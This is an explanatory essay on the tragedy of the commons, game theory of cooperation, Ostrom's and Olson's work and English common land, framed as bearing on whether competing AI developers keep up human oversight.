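# The Tragedy of the Commons, the Logic of Collective Action and Ostrom's Rebuttal, with Their Bearing on AI Oversight

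## Shared resources, public goods and free riding

A collective action problem arises when every member of a group would gain if all did their part, yet each has a reason to hold back. Fishing crews who share a bay face this problem, as do companies that would all profit from a safety standard that none wants to adopt alone. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups seldom act on interests their members share. The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the most famous illustration of the problem in 1968, describing herdsmen who ruin a pasture open to everyone. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom answered both with evidence that users of a shared resource can often make and enforce their own rules.

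Their underlying disagreement is about when competition defeats an interest that all the competitors share, and whether the competitors can prevent this themselves. Scholars have asked this about villages, states and rival firms. The question now arises for AI oversight, the human capacity to check what AI systems do and to correct or stop them, because competition may push developers, businesses and governments to give up that capacity. The answer in any particular case depends on what kind of good the competitors share, who has rights over it, and what each could gain by acting against the shared interest.

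### Four types of goods

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson divided goods into two classes, private and public. A loaf of bread is a private good because whoever eats it leaves none for anyone else, and the baker can refuse to hand it over without payment. National defence is a public good because it protects every resident whether or not they pay, and protecting one takes nothing from another. In 1965 James Buchanan added the club good, which members share while keeping non-members out. In 1977 Vincent and Elinor Ostrom classified goods by exclusion, meaning how hard it is to keep people away from a good, and subtractability, meaning how far one person's use leaves less for others. They added the common-pool resource, for which exclusion is hard and subtractability is high, and renamed club goods "toll goods" because small public bodies provide many of them too.

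| | High subtractability | Low subtractability |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion is difficult | Common-pool resource: a fishery | Public good: national defence |
| Exclusion is easy | Private good: a loaf of bread | Toll good: a theatre |

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) reviewed the evidence gathered in the 22 years after Hardin's article of the same name. They described an exclusion problem, which arises because fish, game and groundwater move about and are expensive to guard, and because nobody can fence the atmosphere. They traced the clash between individual and group interest to subtractability, meaning that one person's use reduces what others gain from the resource. For example, a farmer who pumps more water from an aquifer raises his neighbours' pumping costs once total use nears the rate at which the aquifer refills. Cooperation does not remove this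 property, since even when villagers replant a forest together, a tree that one of them fells is no longer there for the others.

According to *The Ostroms and the Contestable Nature of Goods* (2022), the Ostroms regarded both properties as matters of degree that depend on technology and institutions as well as on the good itself. A television signal that anyone with an aerial can pick up is a public good. If the broadcaster scrambles the signal and sells decoders, it becomes a toll good. So people who share a good can sometimes change what kind of good it is, which also changes the problem they face.

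People overuse common-pool resources and undersupply public goods, the two kinds of good in the top row of the table. Many real cases involve both problems. Farmers who share an irrigation canal, for example, can take too much water from it and neglect to clear its silt. A resource is distinct from the units people take out of it. A fishery is a common-pool resource, but a fish in the hold is the private property of the crew that caught it, so each crew hurries to catch fish before the others do.

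### The resource and its ownership

A good's place in the table does not determine who has rights over it. A lake is a common-pool resource whether it belongs to a village, a company, a government or nobody. Feeny and colleagues distinguished four property regimes. Under open access, nobody has the right to exclude others or limit their use, as in many offshore fisheries before the twentieth century. Under common property, which they call communal property, a defined group keeps outsiders out and makes rules for its own members. The fishing cooperatives on Japan's coast do this with exclusive rights guaranteed by law. Private property gives a person or company the right to exclude others and regulate use, and the owner can usually sell that right. State property gives the right to a government, which can back its decisions with force. These are ideal types, and many resources fall under overlapping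 or conflicting combinations of them.

Economists long wrote "common property" when they meant open access, and the confusion damaged the argument. H. Scott Gordon and Anthony Scott set out the standard theory of the fishery in the 1950s, and Ostrom lists its assumptions in *Reformulating the Commons*: anyone may enter, users own only what they have already harvested, they act independently without communicating, and they make no effort to change these conditions. Each fisherman then counts his own costs and revenues and ignores how his catch affects everyone else's, until the profit the fishery could have yielded is gone. This reasoning is sound for open access, but it does not apply to a group that can exclude outsiders and bind its own members, because such a group does not meet the assumptions.

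A change of legal ownership can also create open access by accident. In 1957 Nepal's government, alarmed by deforestation, nationalised the country's forests, many of which villages had managed as common property. Officials could not guard the forests, and villagers who had lost control of them began to cut trees before others did, which sped up deforestation. In 1976 the government started to experiment with giving communal rights back.

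Private ownership can also fail to prevent waste. In 1889 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania applied the "law of capture" to oil, so that a landowner owned the oil beneath his land only once he had pumped it up. Neighbours above the same pool therefore raced to drain it, drilling more wells than they needed and recovering less oil in total. The known remedy is to assign rights in the whole pool before anyone drills, and Feeny and colleagues report greater efficiency where the rules require this, as on leased land in Wyoming. In Texas and Oklahoma, owners had to negotiate it among themselves, and the cost of doing so kept it rare. Even a sole owner with perfect title may destroy a resource. The mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that a stock of Antarctic blue whales can yield perhaps 5 per cent a year at most, so an owner who discounts the future at a higher rate than that does best to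 hunt the whales to extinction and invest the money.

Feeny and colleagues concluded that private, state and common property have each succeeded in some cases and failed in others, while open access generally fails once demand exceeds what the resource can sustain. Their documented cases were not a random sample, so they cannot show how often each regime succeeds, but they are enough to refute the claim that only private owners or the state can manage a common-pool resource. Feeny and colleagues also counted any sustainable use as a success, even if it was economically wasteful.

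### Free riding and equilibrium

Under any of these regimes, somebody has to patrol the forest, mend the canal or leave the young fish in the water. The whole group benefits, including those who did nothing. Free riding means enjoying a shared benefit without doing one's part.

Economists and psychologists study free riding with the public goods game, whose general form appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Suppose four players have ten tokens each and decide separately whether to put them into a pot. The experimenter triples the pot and divides it equally among all four. If everyone contributes, each ends with 30 tokens. If nobody does, each keeps 10. If three contribute and one holds back, the contributors get 22.5 each and the free rider gets 32.5. A player who contributes ten tokens gets back only 7.5 from his own contribution, whatever the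 other three do, so a player who cares only about his own tokens contributes nothing. In a group of a hundred, he would get back only 0.3, which is close to Olson's central worry about large groups.

When all four players hold back, they have reached a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. The mathematician John Nash developed the idea in his 1950 doctoral dissertation. An equilibrium is stable, but it is not necessarily good for the players. Here everybody ends up with 10 tokens when they could each have had 30.

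The free rider in the game above gains 2.5 tokens by holding back, however many others contribute, but in a fishery the gain depends on what others do. A crew that ignores the catch limit gains more when the other crews observe it, because their restraint leaves more fish in the water. Not fishing at all would help no one, so users of a common-pool resource have to agree on how much to take. The more closely they keep to that agreement, the more any one of them gains by breaking it.

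### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma reduces the problem to two players. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working for the RAND Corporation, tested it on two colleagues in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two suspects, each of whom can go free by testifying against the other. The same structure applies to two fishing crews who have agreed on a catch limit. Each can cooperate by keeping to the limit or defect by exceeding it. In the table below, the first number in each cell is crew A's payoff and the second is crew B's. The values 5, 3, 1 and 0 are those the political scientist Robert Axelrod popularized in the 1980s.

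| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps to the limit, A earns 5 by exceeding it and 3 by observing it. If B exceeds the limit, A earns 1 by exceeding it too and 0 by observing it. A does better by defecting either way, and so does B, so both defect and each earns 1 when each could have earned 3. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. The exact figures matter little as long as their order stays the same. From highest to lowest, they are the temptation to defect alone (5), the reward for mutual cooperation (3), the punishment for mutual defection (1) and the lone cooperator's payoff (0). Many authors add that taking turns at cheating must not yield more than steady cooperation. Here it yields an average of 2.5 per round, less than the 3 from cooperating.

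By this reasoning, neither crew needs to be malicious or even know what the other wants. At least in theory, a promise does not help either, because it changes none of the numbers.

### The assurance game

If a player earns less by abandoning the joint effort than by staying with it, the game becomes an assurance game, often called the stag hunt after a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Two hunters can bring down a stag only if both take part, but either can leave and catch a hare alone.

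| | B hunts the stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts the stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Each hunter wants to hunt the stag if the other does too. There are two Nash equilibria, one in which both hunt the stag and one in which both hunt hare, and both men prefer the first. They may still end up hunting hare, even though neither wants to cheat, because each is unsure of the other. If A thinks B will turn up with probability *p*, the stag is worth 4*p* to him on average and the hare is worth a certain 3, so he joins only if he is more than 75 per cent sure of B. Larger groups make this harder. If ten hunters must all take part and each is 95 per cent likely to come, the probability that the other nine all appear is only about 63 per cent, so each hunter goes after hare.

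The two games differ when the players move one after the other. Once one hunter visibly sets off after the stag, his partner does best to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with David Hume's example of two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain from the other's help, but the farmer who is helped today has nothing to gain by returning the help tomorrow. His neighbour foresees this and offers none, so both lose their harvests even though they can act in sequence.

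### What repetition changes

Crews who fish the same bay meet again next season, so each can answer defection today with defection later. This threat can't sustain cooperation if both crews know which season is the last, are fully rational, and are sure that the other is too. They have nothing to lose by defecting in the last season. Since they will defect then whatever happens in the season before, they have nothing to lose by defecting in that season either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier season. In practice, people seldom behave this way in long games, except near the end.

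Take away the known last round and the argument has nowhere to begin. Let *w* be the weight a player puts on the next round compared with this one, a number between 0 and 1. It covers both impatience and the chance that there will be no next round: a firm that discounts next year's profit by 10 per cent and sees a 60 per cent chance that its rival will still be there has a *w* of 0.54. Suppose that both players cooperate until somebody defects and that both then defect for ever. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Discounted Repeated Games*, work out what this threat achieves with the payoffs above. A player who always cooperates expects

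3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*).

A player who defects now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round:

5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).

Cooperating yields at least as much as defecting when 2*w*/(1 − *w*) is 2 or more, that is, when *w* is at least 0.5. The general threshold is the gain from a single defection divided by the gap between the temptation and punishment payoffs, and the online textbook *Repeated Games* applies the same formula to these numbers: (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. If the temptation rises to 10, the threshold rises to 7/9, or about 0.78. A larger temptation can therefore end cooperation even among people who are as patient as before. The threat is also credible, because once both players are defecting, neither can gain by returning to cooperation alone.

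Above the threshold, the players are in effect in an assurance game. Take *w* = 0.75 and suppose each player must choose at the start either to cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever, or to defect in every round. If both choose to cooperate, each gets a total of 12. If only one does, he gets 3 and the defector gets 8. If both defect, each gets 4. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile for a player who thinks the other is at least 20 per cent likely to cooperate. At *w* = 0.5 he would need to be certain.

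Repetition makes cooperation possible but not inevitable. Constant defection remains an equilibrium, and game theorists' folk theorems show that almost any level of cooperation between none and all can be one too. With so many equilibria, players may disagree about which to settle on. The forum post *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* gives the example of Alice and Bob, who prefer different pubs but would each much rather be in the wrong pub together than in the right one alone. Meeting at either pub is an equilibrium, but the one that gives Alice a payoff of 20 gives Bob only 10. Similarly, rivals who all want a common rule can disagree over whose rule to adopt.

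All of this depends on defection being noticed, and the calculation above assumes that the other player notices at once and retaliates in the next round. If the defector can collect 5 for four rounds before anyone finds out, the threshold rises to about 0.84, and if nobody ever finds out, no degree of patience is enough to sustain cooperation. False alarms also do harm. Under permanent retaliation, a single misread move ends cooperation for good. When two players follow tit for tat, the milder rule of copying the other player's last move, and each occasionally slips, they get into long runs of alternating retaliation, and their average payoff falls from the 3 of steady cooperation towards 2.25. In one computer tournament that altered a tenth of all moves at random, tit for tat came sixth of 21 entries, behind a more forgiving rule that retaliates only after two defections in a row.

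The type of game determines what kind of help a group needs. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, trust does not help, because a player who is sure the other will cooperate earns the most by defecting. Someone has to change the payoffs. A fine of 3 on every defection would be enough here, since it cuts the temptation payoff from 5 to 2 and makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does, but someone also has to detect defections and collect the fine. In an assurance problem, the players already want to cooperate, and it may be enough that each can see what the others are doing or that one of them visibly goes first. A group that mistakes one game for the other may pay for policing it does not need, or rely on goodwill and leave its honest members with nothing. Anyone who wants rival AI developers to keep up human oversight faces the same choice, and the answer depends on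 whether a developer that expected its rivals to hold back would still want to race ahead.

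## Hardin's tragedy of the commons

Garrett Hardin came to the commons through the problem of overpopulation. As a zoology student at the University of Chicago, he learned from the ecologist W. C. Allee about Thomas Malthus, who held that population tends to outgrow the food supply. His doctoral research at Stanford dealt with the limits of population growth in single-celled organisms, according to Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute. In 1968 he had to give an address as retiring president of the Pacific division of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and he chose population as his subject. In *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1998) recalled that he had started from Adam Smith's idea that people pursuing their own gain will together produce the best result for everyone. After six drafts he still found fault with his conclusions,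 and he abandoned Smith's idea. *Science* published the essay that December.

### The herdsman's reasoning

Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, asked readers to picture a pasture open to all. War, poaching and disease may keep the herds small for centuries, but once peace comes, they grow until the pasture can feed no more animals. Each herdsman asks what he would gain by adding one more. He keeps all the proceeds when he sells it, so Hardin put the gain at nearly +1. The animal also adds to the overgrazing, but all the herdsmen share that loss, so its owner bears only a fraction of −1. He adds the animal, and then another, and every other herdsman reasons the same way. Hardin concluded that the system forces every herdsman to keep enlarging his herd "without limit", and that "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." He took the word "tragedy" from the philosopher Alfred North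 Whitehead, who used it for the remorseless working of things. Hardin was therefore claiming that ruin is inevitable, a stronger claim than that open pastures tend to be overcrowded.

Taken literally, Hardin's two figures cancel, because an animal worth 1 to its owner does damage worth 1 to the herdsmen as a group. The damage has to exceed the gain before the group ends up worse off. Suppose ten herdsmen share the pasture equally, and an extra animal worth 1 does damage worth 4. Its owner bears 0.4 and gains 0.6 overall, while the other nine lose 3.6. If the damage is 12, the owner's share is 1.2, and self-interest alone stops him from adding the animal. In a group of ten, then, self-interest leads herdsmen to add animals that make the group worse off only when the damage is between one and ten times the gain. To conclude that herds grow without limit, Hardin needed to assume that the damage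 never reaches the upper figure, however crowded the pasture becomes.

### Lloyd and Gordon

Hardin credited the pasture example to William Forster Lloyd, whom he called a mathematical amateur. Lloyd had lectured in mathematics at Christ Church, Oxford, and held the university's chair of political economy when he published *Two Lectures on the Checks to Population* in 1833. He argued that a man who adds cattle to his own fully stocked field gains nothing, because they eat what his other cattle would have eaten. On a common, the added cattle take food from everyone's cattle, and only a small part of it from his. In the passage reprinted in EncycloSearch's *William Forster Lloyd*, Lloyd then added a sentence that Hardin left out: "In a common, also, there is in like manner a point of saturation." He meant a number of cattle beyond which no prudent man would add more. Opening the fields to all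 would move that point, but Lloyd did not claim that this would remove it.

Wolloch (2018), in *Before the Tragedy of the Commons*, points out that Lloyd used pasture only as a simile while discussing how child labour affected the condition of the working class. As the British magazine *The Land* notes, Hardin took Lloyd's fair observation about people who profit from what they share and added the claim that the outcome was inevitable.

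Gordon made the same idea precise in his 1954 theory of the fishery. A skipper deciding whether to fish in a fishery looks at what the average boat earns there, since he can expect to earn the same. New boats keep arriving until the average catch is worth only what the trip costs.

Hardin's herdsmen never reach such a point, and economists who study property rights have criticized him for this. Karpoff (2022), in *The Tragedy of “The Tragedy of the Commons”*, argues that earlier economists had a more general account. They traced the problem to rights of use that exclude nobody, and they counted the value that users waste, whether or not they exhaust the resource. A fishery full of fish can be worth nothing to its fishermen if too many boats work it. Karpoff adds that this older account leads to remedies that rely less on coercion than Hardin's do.

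### Pollution

Hardin then applied the same reasoning to pollution. A polluter adds something to the commons instead of taking something out, as the herdsman does, but the calculation is much the same. His share of the damage his waste does is smaller than the cost of cleaning it up. Suppose ten factories stand on a lake. Each can treat its waste at a cost of 3, or discharge it and cause damage of 10, which falls equally on all ten. A factory that discharges saves 3 and suffers 1 from its own waste, so all ten discharge. Each then suffers damage of 10, when it would have paid only 3 if all of them had treated their waste.

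This case fits Hardin's arithmetic better than the pasture does. A herdsman gains less from an extra cow as others add theirs, because the grass runs out and the cow gets thinner. The factory saves the same 3 on treatment however dirty the lake already is, so it has no financial reason of its own to stop until it runs out of waste. Self-interest therefore restrains users less when they gain by skipping a costly precaution than when they compete for a crop.

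Hardin also saw that private property, his favourite protection for pasture, works badly against pollution. Air and flowing water are hard to fence, and an owner whose land runs to the middle of a stream may think he has a natural right to muddy it. For pollution he wanted laws, or taxes that make it cheaper to treat waste than to dump it. He also used pollution to argue that the morality of an act depends on the state of the system at the time. A plainsman of the early nineteenth century could kill a bison, cut out the tongue and leave the rest without wasting anything that mattered, but the same act would appal people when only a few thousand bison were left.

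### Population

Hardin used both examples to support a conclusion about family size. He argued that if each family had to live on its own resources, parents who had too many children would leave fewer descendants, and the public would have no reason to interfere. But a welfare state, in his view, feeds children whatever their parents do, which turns its resources into a commons and lets parents of large families leave part of the cost to others. He therefore rejected a 1967 United Nations statement that left decisions about family size to the family, and wrote that the freedom to breed would "bring ruin to all".

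Women worldwide had about five children each on average in the late 1960s, and they now have well under three. China used compulsion, but most of the countries where births fell did not. Hardin had predicted that free choice would lead to ruin, but in rich countries it has led to birth rates too low to replace the population. He had also remarked that no prosperous population had held its growth at zero for any length of time, and Japan's population has been shrinking since about 2010. He made the same mistake as he had with cattle, treating the private gain from one more child as fixed. In practice, parents wanted fewer children as they grew richer, stayed longer at school and saw more of their children survive. Hardin's critics can still accept that people can impose costs on one another by having children.

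### Why Hardin distrusted conscience

Hardin had two arguments against relying on herdsmen to hold back because they know where overgrazing leads. The first came from Charles Galton Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist. Some people will respond to an appeal to have fewer children and others will not. Those who ignore it will have more children, and if they pass on their attitude, by inheritance or upbringing, the responsive people will gradually die out. Hardin thought the same would happen whenever society asks someone exploiting a commons to restrain himself. The second argument was psychological. A man who hears such an appeal receives two messages at once: that others will condemn him if he refuses, and that they will secretly think him a simpleton if he agrees.

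Selection acts slowly on how many children people have, and Darwin spoke of hundreds of generations, but it can work much faster among competitors. Hardin's later encyclopedia entry, *Tragedy of the Commons*, borrows James Madison's remark that if men were angels, they would need no government. A selfish herdsman gains on those who show restraint. Some of them then see that they are losing and stop restraining themselves, so a single offender can be enough to spoil the pasture. This can happen even if most of the herdsmen are not selfish, but only if the offender goes unpunished and the others cannot shut him out.

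The same entry describes a case that conflicts with the rule. The Hutterites, a religious people in the north-western United States, live in colonies where members contribute what they can and receive what they need. Hardin reported that shame keeps such a colony working until it approaches 150 people, after which some members begin to contribute too little and ask for too much. The case shows, as Hardin concluded, that group size matters. It also means that people in small enough groups can restrain each other without fences or police, which readers of the 1968 essay would hardly have expected.

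### Coercion by agreement

Hardin's general remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by the majority of the people affected. To prevent bank robbery, for example, society keeps the bank from being a commons instead of appealing to the robber's sense of responsibility. Coercion can stop short of prohibition. A city can moderate shoppers' use of parking spaces with meters and fines for overstaying, and leave each driver to decide what the space is worth to him. Hardin thought visitors were wearing out the national parks. The options he listed were to sell the parks or to keep them public and ration entry by auction, merit, lottery or queue. He found all of these objectionable but thought the public had to choose one.

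Hardin admitted that private property lets people inherit fortunes they don't deserve, but he defended it because "Injustice is preferable to total ruin." This argument depends on ruin being the alternative. If an open pasture merely yields less than it could, a herdsman who stands to lose his grazing in the reform may reasonably prefer to leave the pasture open.

Hardin also worried about officials. No statute can list every condition under which it is safe to burn rubbish in a yard, so legislators leave the details to administrators. Administrators who judge each case by its effect on the whole system are, he wrote, "singularly liable to corruption". He quoted the Roman question of who will watch the watchers, and called for "corrective feedbacks" to keep custodians honest, but did not describe any.

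The political scientist Beryl Crowe (1969), in *The Tragedy of the Commons Revisited*, thought this the weak point of Hardin's scheme. Crowe listed three things that Hardin had taken for granted: that people can find a common standard for weighing their different values, that they can agree on coercion and make it effective, and that the administrators will go on protecting the commons. Crowe challenged the last assumption by describing a life cycle of regulatory agencies. Public outcry forces the government to create an agency, and the reassured public then stops paying attention. The organised interests that want to exploit the resource keep up their pressure until the agency serves them and recruits its staff from among them. This life cycle remains relevant because it follows from the same reasoning as the herdsman's. A regulated firm gains a great deal by influencing the agency, while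 each citizen gains almost nothing by watching it. Crowe's case against the other two assumptions has dated, since it rested on the unrest of the late 1960s and on guerrilla wars abroad. Hardin took the criticism seriously enough to reprint it in *Managing the Commons*, a collection he edited with John Baden in 1977.

### Five premises and a game

The herdsman's story depends on five premises. Anyone may use the pasture. Each user takes the whole gain from his own animals but shares the damage with the others. The users do not talk to each other. They cannot change the rules. Each user always gains enough from another animal to make adding it worthwhile.

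Hardin's argument that herders share the damage from overgrazing holds wherever people own their animals privately and graze them on common land. The incentive to overgraze weakens as the group gets smaller, since a herder who owns half the cattle bears half the damage and a sole user bears all of it.

Ostrom, with the economists Roy Gardner and James Walker, later turned Gordon's model into a game in which anyone can check the premise about gains. Each of eight users has a stock of tokens, which stand for effort or money. A token spent elsewhere earns 5. If the users together put *X* tokens into the shared resource, it returns

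23*X* − 0.25*X*²

in total, and they divide this in proportion to the tokens each put in. A token in the resource therefore earns 23 − 0.25*X*, which falls as the resource gets more crowded. Take away the 5 it could have earned elsewhere, and its surplus is 18 − 0.25*X*. The surplus for the whole group is 18*X* − 0.25*X*². This is greatest at 36 tokens, where it comes to 324.

Now take one user with *x* tokens in the resource who is thinking of adding a little more. Each extra token brings him a surplus of 18 − 0.25*X*. It also lowers the return on every token already there by 0.25. That costs the group 0.25*X*, of which he bears only 0.25*x*. He goes on adding until the two are equal:

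18 − 0.25*X* = 0.25*x*.

If *n* users are all alike, each has *x* = *X*/*n*, and the total settles at

*X* = 72*n*/(*n* + 1).

For eight users, *X* is 64 tokens, or 8 each, which is the game's Nash equilibrium. The group's surplus is then 18 × 64 − 0.25 × 64² = 128, compared with a possible 324. Putting the formula for *X* into the group's surplus and dividing by 324 gives the share of the possible surplus that *n* users keep, 4*n*/(*n* + 1)².

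| Users | Tokens in the resource | Surplus | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 324 | 100% |
| 2 | 48 | 288 | 89% |
| 8 | 64 | 128 | 40% |
| 20 | 68.6 | 59 | 18% |
| 100 | 71.3 | 13 | 4% |

Hardin's +1 and −1 match the effects of adding one more token when the resource already holds 36, the best total for the group. That token earns its owner a surplus of about 9 and does damage of about 9, so the group neither gains nor loses. With eight equal users, the owner bears only an eighth of the damage, so he adds the token. The other users do the same, and each further token earns less and does more damage. At 64 tokens, one more would earn 2 and do damage of 16. The owner's share of that damage would also be 2, so he stops.

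The waste is large, because eight users together put in 64 tokens and get back 448, when 36 tokens would have returned 504. As the number of users grows, their total approaches but never exceeds 72 tokens, the point at which a token earns the same 5 in the resource as anywhere else. At that limit the whole surplus is gone, which is Gordon's result, but the resource still returns 360, about two thirds of the most it could give.

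Literal ruin requires the extra assumption that the tokens are worth nothing elsewhere. With very many users, the total would then approach 92 tokens, at which the resource returns nothing. Resources that grow back slowly are also at greater risk than in the game, because the game starts afresh each round, while a pasture grazed bare this summer may carry less grass next year. In Gordon's fishery, fish become more expensive to catch as they become scarcer, so boats leave before the fish are gone. Where the last animals are valuable and easy to find, hunters have no such reason to stop. Hardin's examples of whales and bison are closer to this pattern than his cattle are.

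Users with free access to a scarce resource have a reason to take too much, and the waste grows with the number of users. It also depends on the cost of taking more and how quickly the resource recovers. Hardin gave no figures for any of these factors.

The two premises about talking and changing the rules are harder to defend, because Hardin dropped one of them halfway through the essay. His herdsmen can only add cattle, but his citizens meet, vote and tax themselves to escape "the horror of the commons". Nothing in the story explains why people who can agree on parking meters could not agree on a limit to their herds. If they can, the tragedy happens only where people fail to agree. The users whom Feeny and colleagues described did agree, and villages in England, where Lloyd found his illustration, had done so for centuries.

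### The English commons

Only people with certain rights could use English common land. Leigh Shaw-Taylor (2025), in *Who had access to common land?*, estimates that perhaps half of England and Wales was common land in 1500, but "common" meant that several people held rights over it. The lord of the manor owned the waste, the permanent rough grazing. Villagers owned separate strips in the arable fields and plots in the meadows, and after the harvest they turned their animals out over the whole. Anyone who wanted to graze animals needed a common right, which came with holding land in the fields or living in certain cottages.

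The holders also faced limits on how many animals they could graze. In the Middle Ages many manors let a commoner graze in summer only as many animals as he could feed through the winter with hay from his own land. Over time villages tended to replace this custom with stints, fixed numbers of animals for each right. A cottage commonly carried a stint of two cows and six to ten sheep. A farmer might be allowed one cow for every 30 acres he held in the open fields. The manor court, a local court held under the lord's authority, wrote these numbers into the by-laws.

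In the game, a stint of this kind would raise each user's surplus from 16 to 40.5 if the eight users held each other to 4.5 tokens each. Each would still have a strong reason to cheat, because a user who broke the limit while the other seven kept it would do best to put in 20.25 tokens, for a surplus of about 102.5. A stint therefore needs someone to count each user's cattle.

Susan Jane Buck Cox made the historical objection to Hardin in *No Tragedy on the Commons* (Buck, 1985). She argued that only certain individuals had inherited or received the right to use the English common, and that the system succeeded in its time. She attributed its decline partly to land reforms and the Industrial Revolution, and partly to widespread abuse of the rules. The abuse partly supports Hardin's argument, because rules that many commoners broke were not holding self-interest in check, at least by the end.

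Most historians, however, have accepted the judgment of contemporaries that the open fields were wretchedly inefficient, McCloskey reports in *The enclosure of open fields*, with shared grazing that led to overuse and spread disease among the animals. Lloyd himself asked why the cattle on a common were "so puny and stunted" and the ground so bare. Poor cattle on worn grass that still survives for centuries are roughly what we would expect from the game if limits existed and people only partly kept to them. Limits that were too generous from the start could also have produced this result.

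Winchester and Straughton (2010), in *Stints and sustainability*, find that growing pressure on the grass was only one reason for introducing stints, and that some stints in the northern uplands grew out of paid grazing on private forest pastures. Stinting also turned grazing rights into a commodity that owners could sell separately from their farms. *Co-operation and conflict* describes how commoners of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries fought over shared land by means ranging from gossip and petty violence to lawsuits and rebellion.

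Excluding people from the commons helped preserve the grass, to the detriment of the poor. Shaw-Taylor examined Weston Turville in Buckinghamshire, where 53 cottages had common rights in 1798. Labourers made up 64 per cent of the village's adult men but only 13 to 18 per cent of the tenants of those cottages, while farmers held 69 per cent of the tenancies. From this and similar studies in the south-east Midlands, he concludes that about 85 per cent of agricultural labourers had no access to common land at the end of the eighteenth century. His estimate covers one part of the country late in the system's life, and he allows that more labourers may have had rights earlier, though he knows of no positive evidence for it. Parliament's enclosure acts, which abolished common rights and gave their owners private plots instead, took nothing from people without such rights.

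None of this refutes Hardin's reasoning about a pasture that is open to everyone. But the pastures Lloyd's readers knew were usually restricted, and a village could limit its herds without dividing the land into private fields.

### The unmanaged commons

Hardin came to accept the point. In 1991 and 1994 he published papers under the title "The Tragedy of the Unmanaged Commons", and in 1998 he wrote that his "weightiest mistake" had been to leave out the word "unmanaged". He explained that he and Lloyd had analysed only commons where people feel free to help themselves. He thought a managed commons might succeed or fail, depending on the details, but still held that in an unmanaged one overuse reduces the carrying capacity and "ruin is inevitable".

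Hardin's encyclopedia entry narrows the claim further. He conceded that an unmanaged commons can work while goods are not scarce, as with the wild game that early American settlers hunted, and he credited stinting with saving some of England's old pastures. The remaining claim covers only resources that are scarce, in heavy demand and without effective rules. It is much more defensible than his 1968 claim, but "inevitable" still overstates it, because eight users in the commons game keep 40 per cent of the surplus without any management.

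His best evidence for the narrower claim was a set of satellite photographs of northern Africa from 1974. They showed a dark patch of 390 square miles, which turned out to be a fenced ranch full of grass in the middle of devastated land. Its owners had divided it into five parts and moved their animals to a new one each year, so that each part rested for four years in five. Outside the fence, nomads grazed their herds without such limits, and many cattle and people died in the drought of the early 1970s. The contrast supports Hardin on the danger of grazing without rules, but it can't show that private ownership made the difference, because the ranch also differed from its surroundings in fencing and rotation. The comparison also includes no pasture that a group of herdsmen had agreed to rotate.

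Hardin never found a proper place for a commons managed by its own users. He held that a managed commons is either socialism or the private property of free enterprise, and he classed the English village that limited each commoner's grazing as socialism. Yet the villagers set those limits, called stints, themselves in the manor court. They did not own the pasture privately, and no distant state managed it for them. Someone had to draw up the by-laws, count the animals and report neighbours who grazed too many, and every commoner gained from that work whether or not he helped with it. Hardin did not explain why a herdsman who, on his account, gains by adding a cow would give up a day to sit in the court that forbids it.

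## Olson's logic of collective action

Olson (1965) answered the question about the manor court in *The Logic of Collective Action*, three years before Hardin published his essay. He argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not work for the common benefit unless somebody forces them to or offers them something extra for it.

Olson's argument contradicted a view common across the social sciences. Economists writing about trade unions, Marxists writing about class and American political scientists writing about pressure groups all assumed that people with a shared interest will act on it, much as an individual acts on his own interest. They thought this followed from self-interest, since rational people would pursue a goal if they would all gain from reaching it. Olson replied that it does not follow, because in a large group each member does better to free ride on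 the others, even when everyone agrees on the goal and how to reach it.

Olson's argument covers any good that a group cannot feasibly withhold from some members once others have it. A tariff is such a good for the producers it protects, though it harms their customers. A parade is such a good for people whose windows overlook the route, but not for people who have to buy tickets to watch from the stands.

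Olson argued that members of a large organisation have no reason to pay their dues out of fear that everybody else will stop if they do. The loss of one subscription adds nothing noticeable to anyone else's bill, so nobody else leaves because of it. He also argued that loyalty or ideology does not make up for what self-interest lacks, using the state as his example. The state can call on patriotism and supplies the law and order that every business needs, yet no major state in modern history has managed to live on voluntary contributions. This shows that goodwill does not raise enough money for an army, though it may still raise some.

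### When one member pays for everyone

Olson used a little calculus to work out when a member will act alone. Let *T* be the amount of the collective good, *V* its value to the whole group and *C* its cost. A member gets a fraction *F* of the group's value. If nobody else will pay, he supplies the good himself when his own gain exceeds the entire cost:

*F* × *V* > *C*.

He then buys more of it until another unit would cost him as much as it brings him. At that point, his fraction of the group's marginal gain equals the marginal cost:

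*F* × d*V*/d*T* = d*C*/d*T*.

Suppose that *T* units of a collective good are worth 12*T* to a group and cost 2 + *T*². The 2 is a fixed cost, such as the cost of setting up an office, and Olson thought that nearly every collective good has one. The group does best with 6 units, where the marginal cost, 2*T*, equals the 12 that each unit is worth. Those 6 units are worth 72 and cost 38, for a net gain of 34.

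A member who gets half the gain values each unit at 6. He buys 3 units, the point at which the marginal cost, 2*T*, reaches 6. He gains 18, pays 11 and nets 7, while the others gain 18 between them without paying. A member who gets a tenth of the gain values each unit at 1.2. If he bought any, his best amount would be 0.6 units, which would bring him 0.72 and cost 2.36, so he buys none. In this example, a member who gets a fraction *F* of the gain and acts alone nets 36*F*² − 2, which is positive only if *F* is above about 24 per cent.

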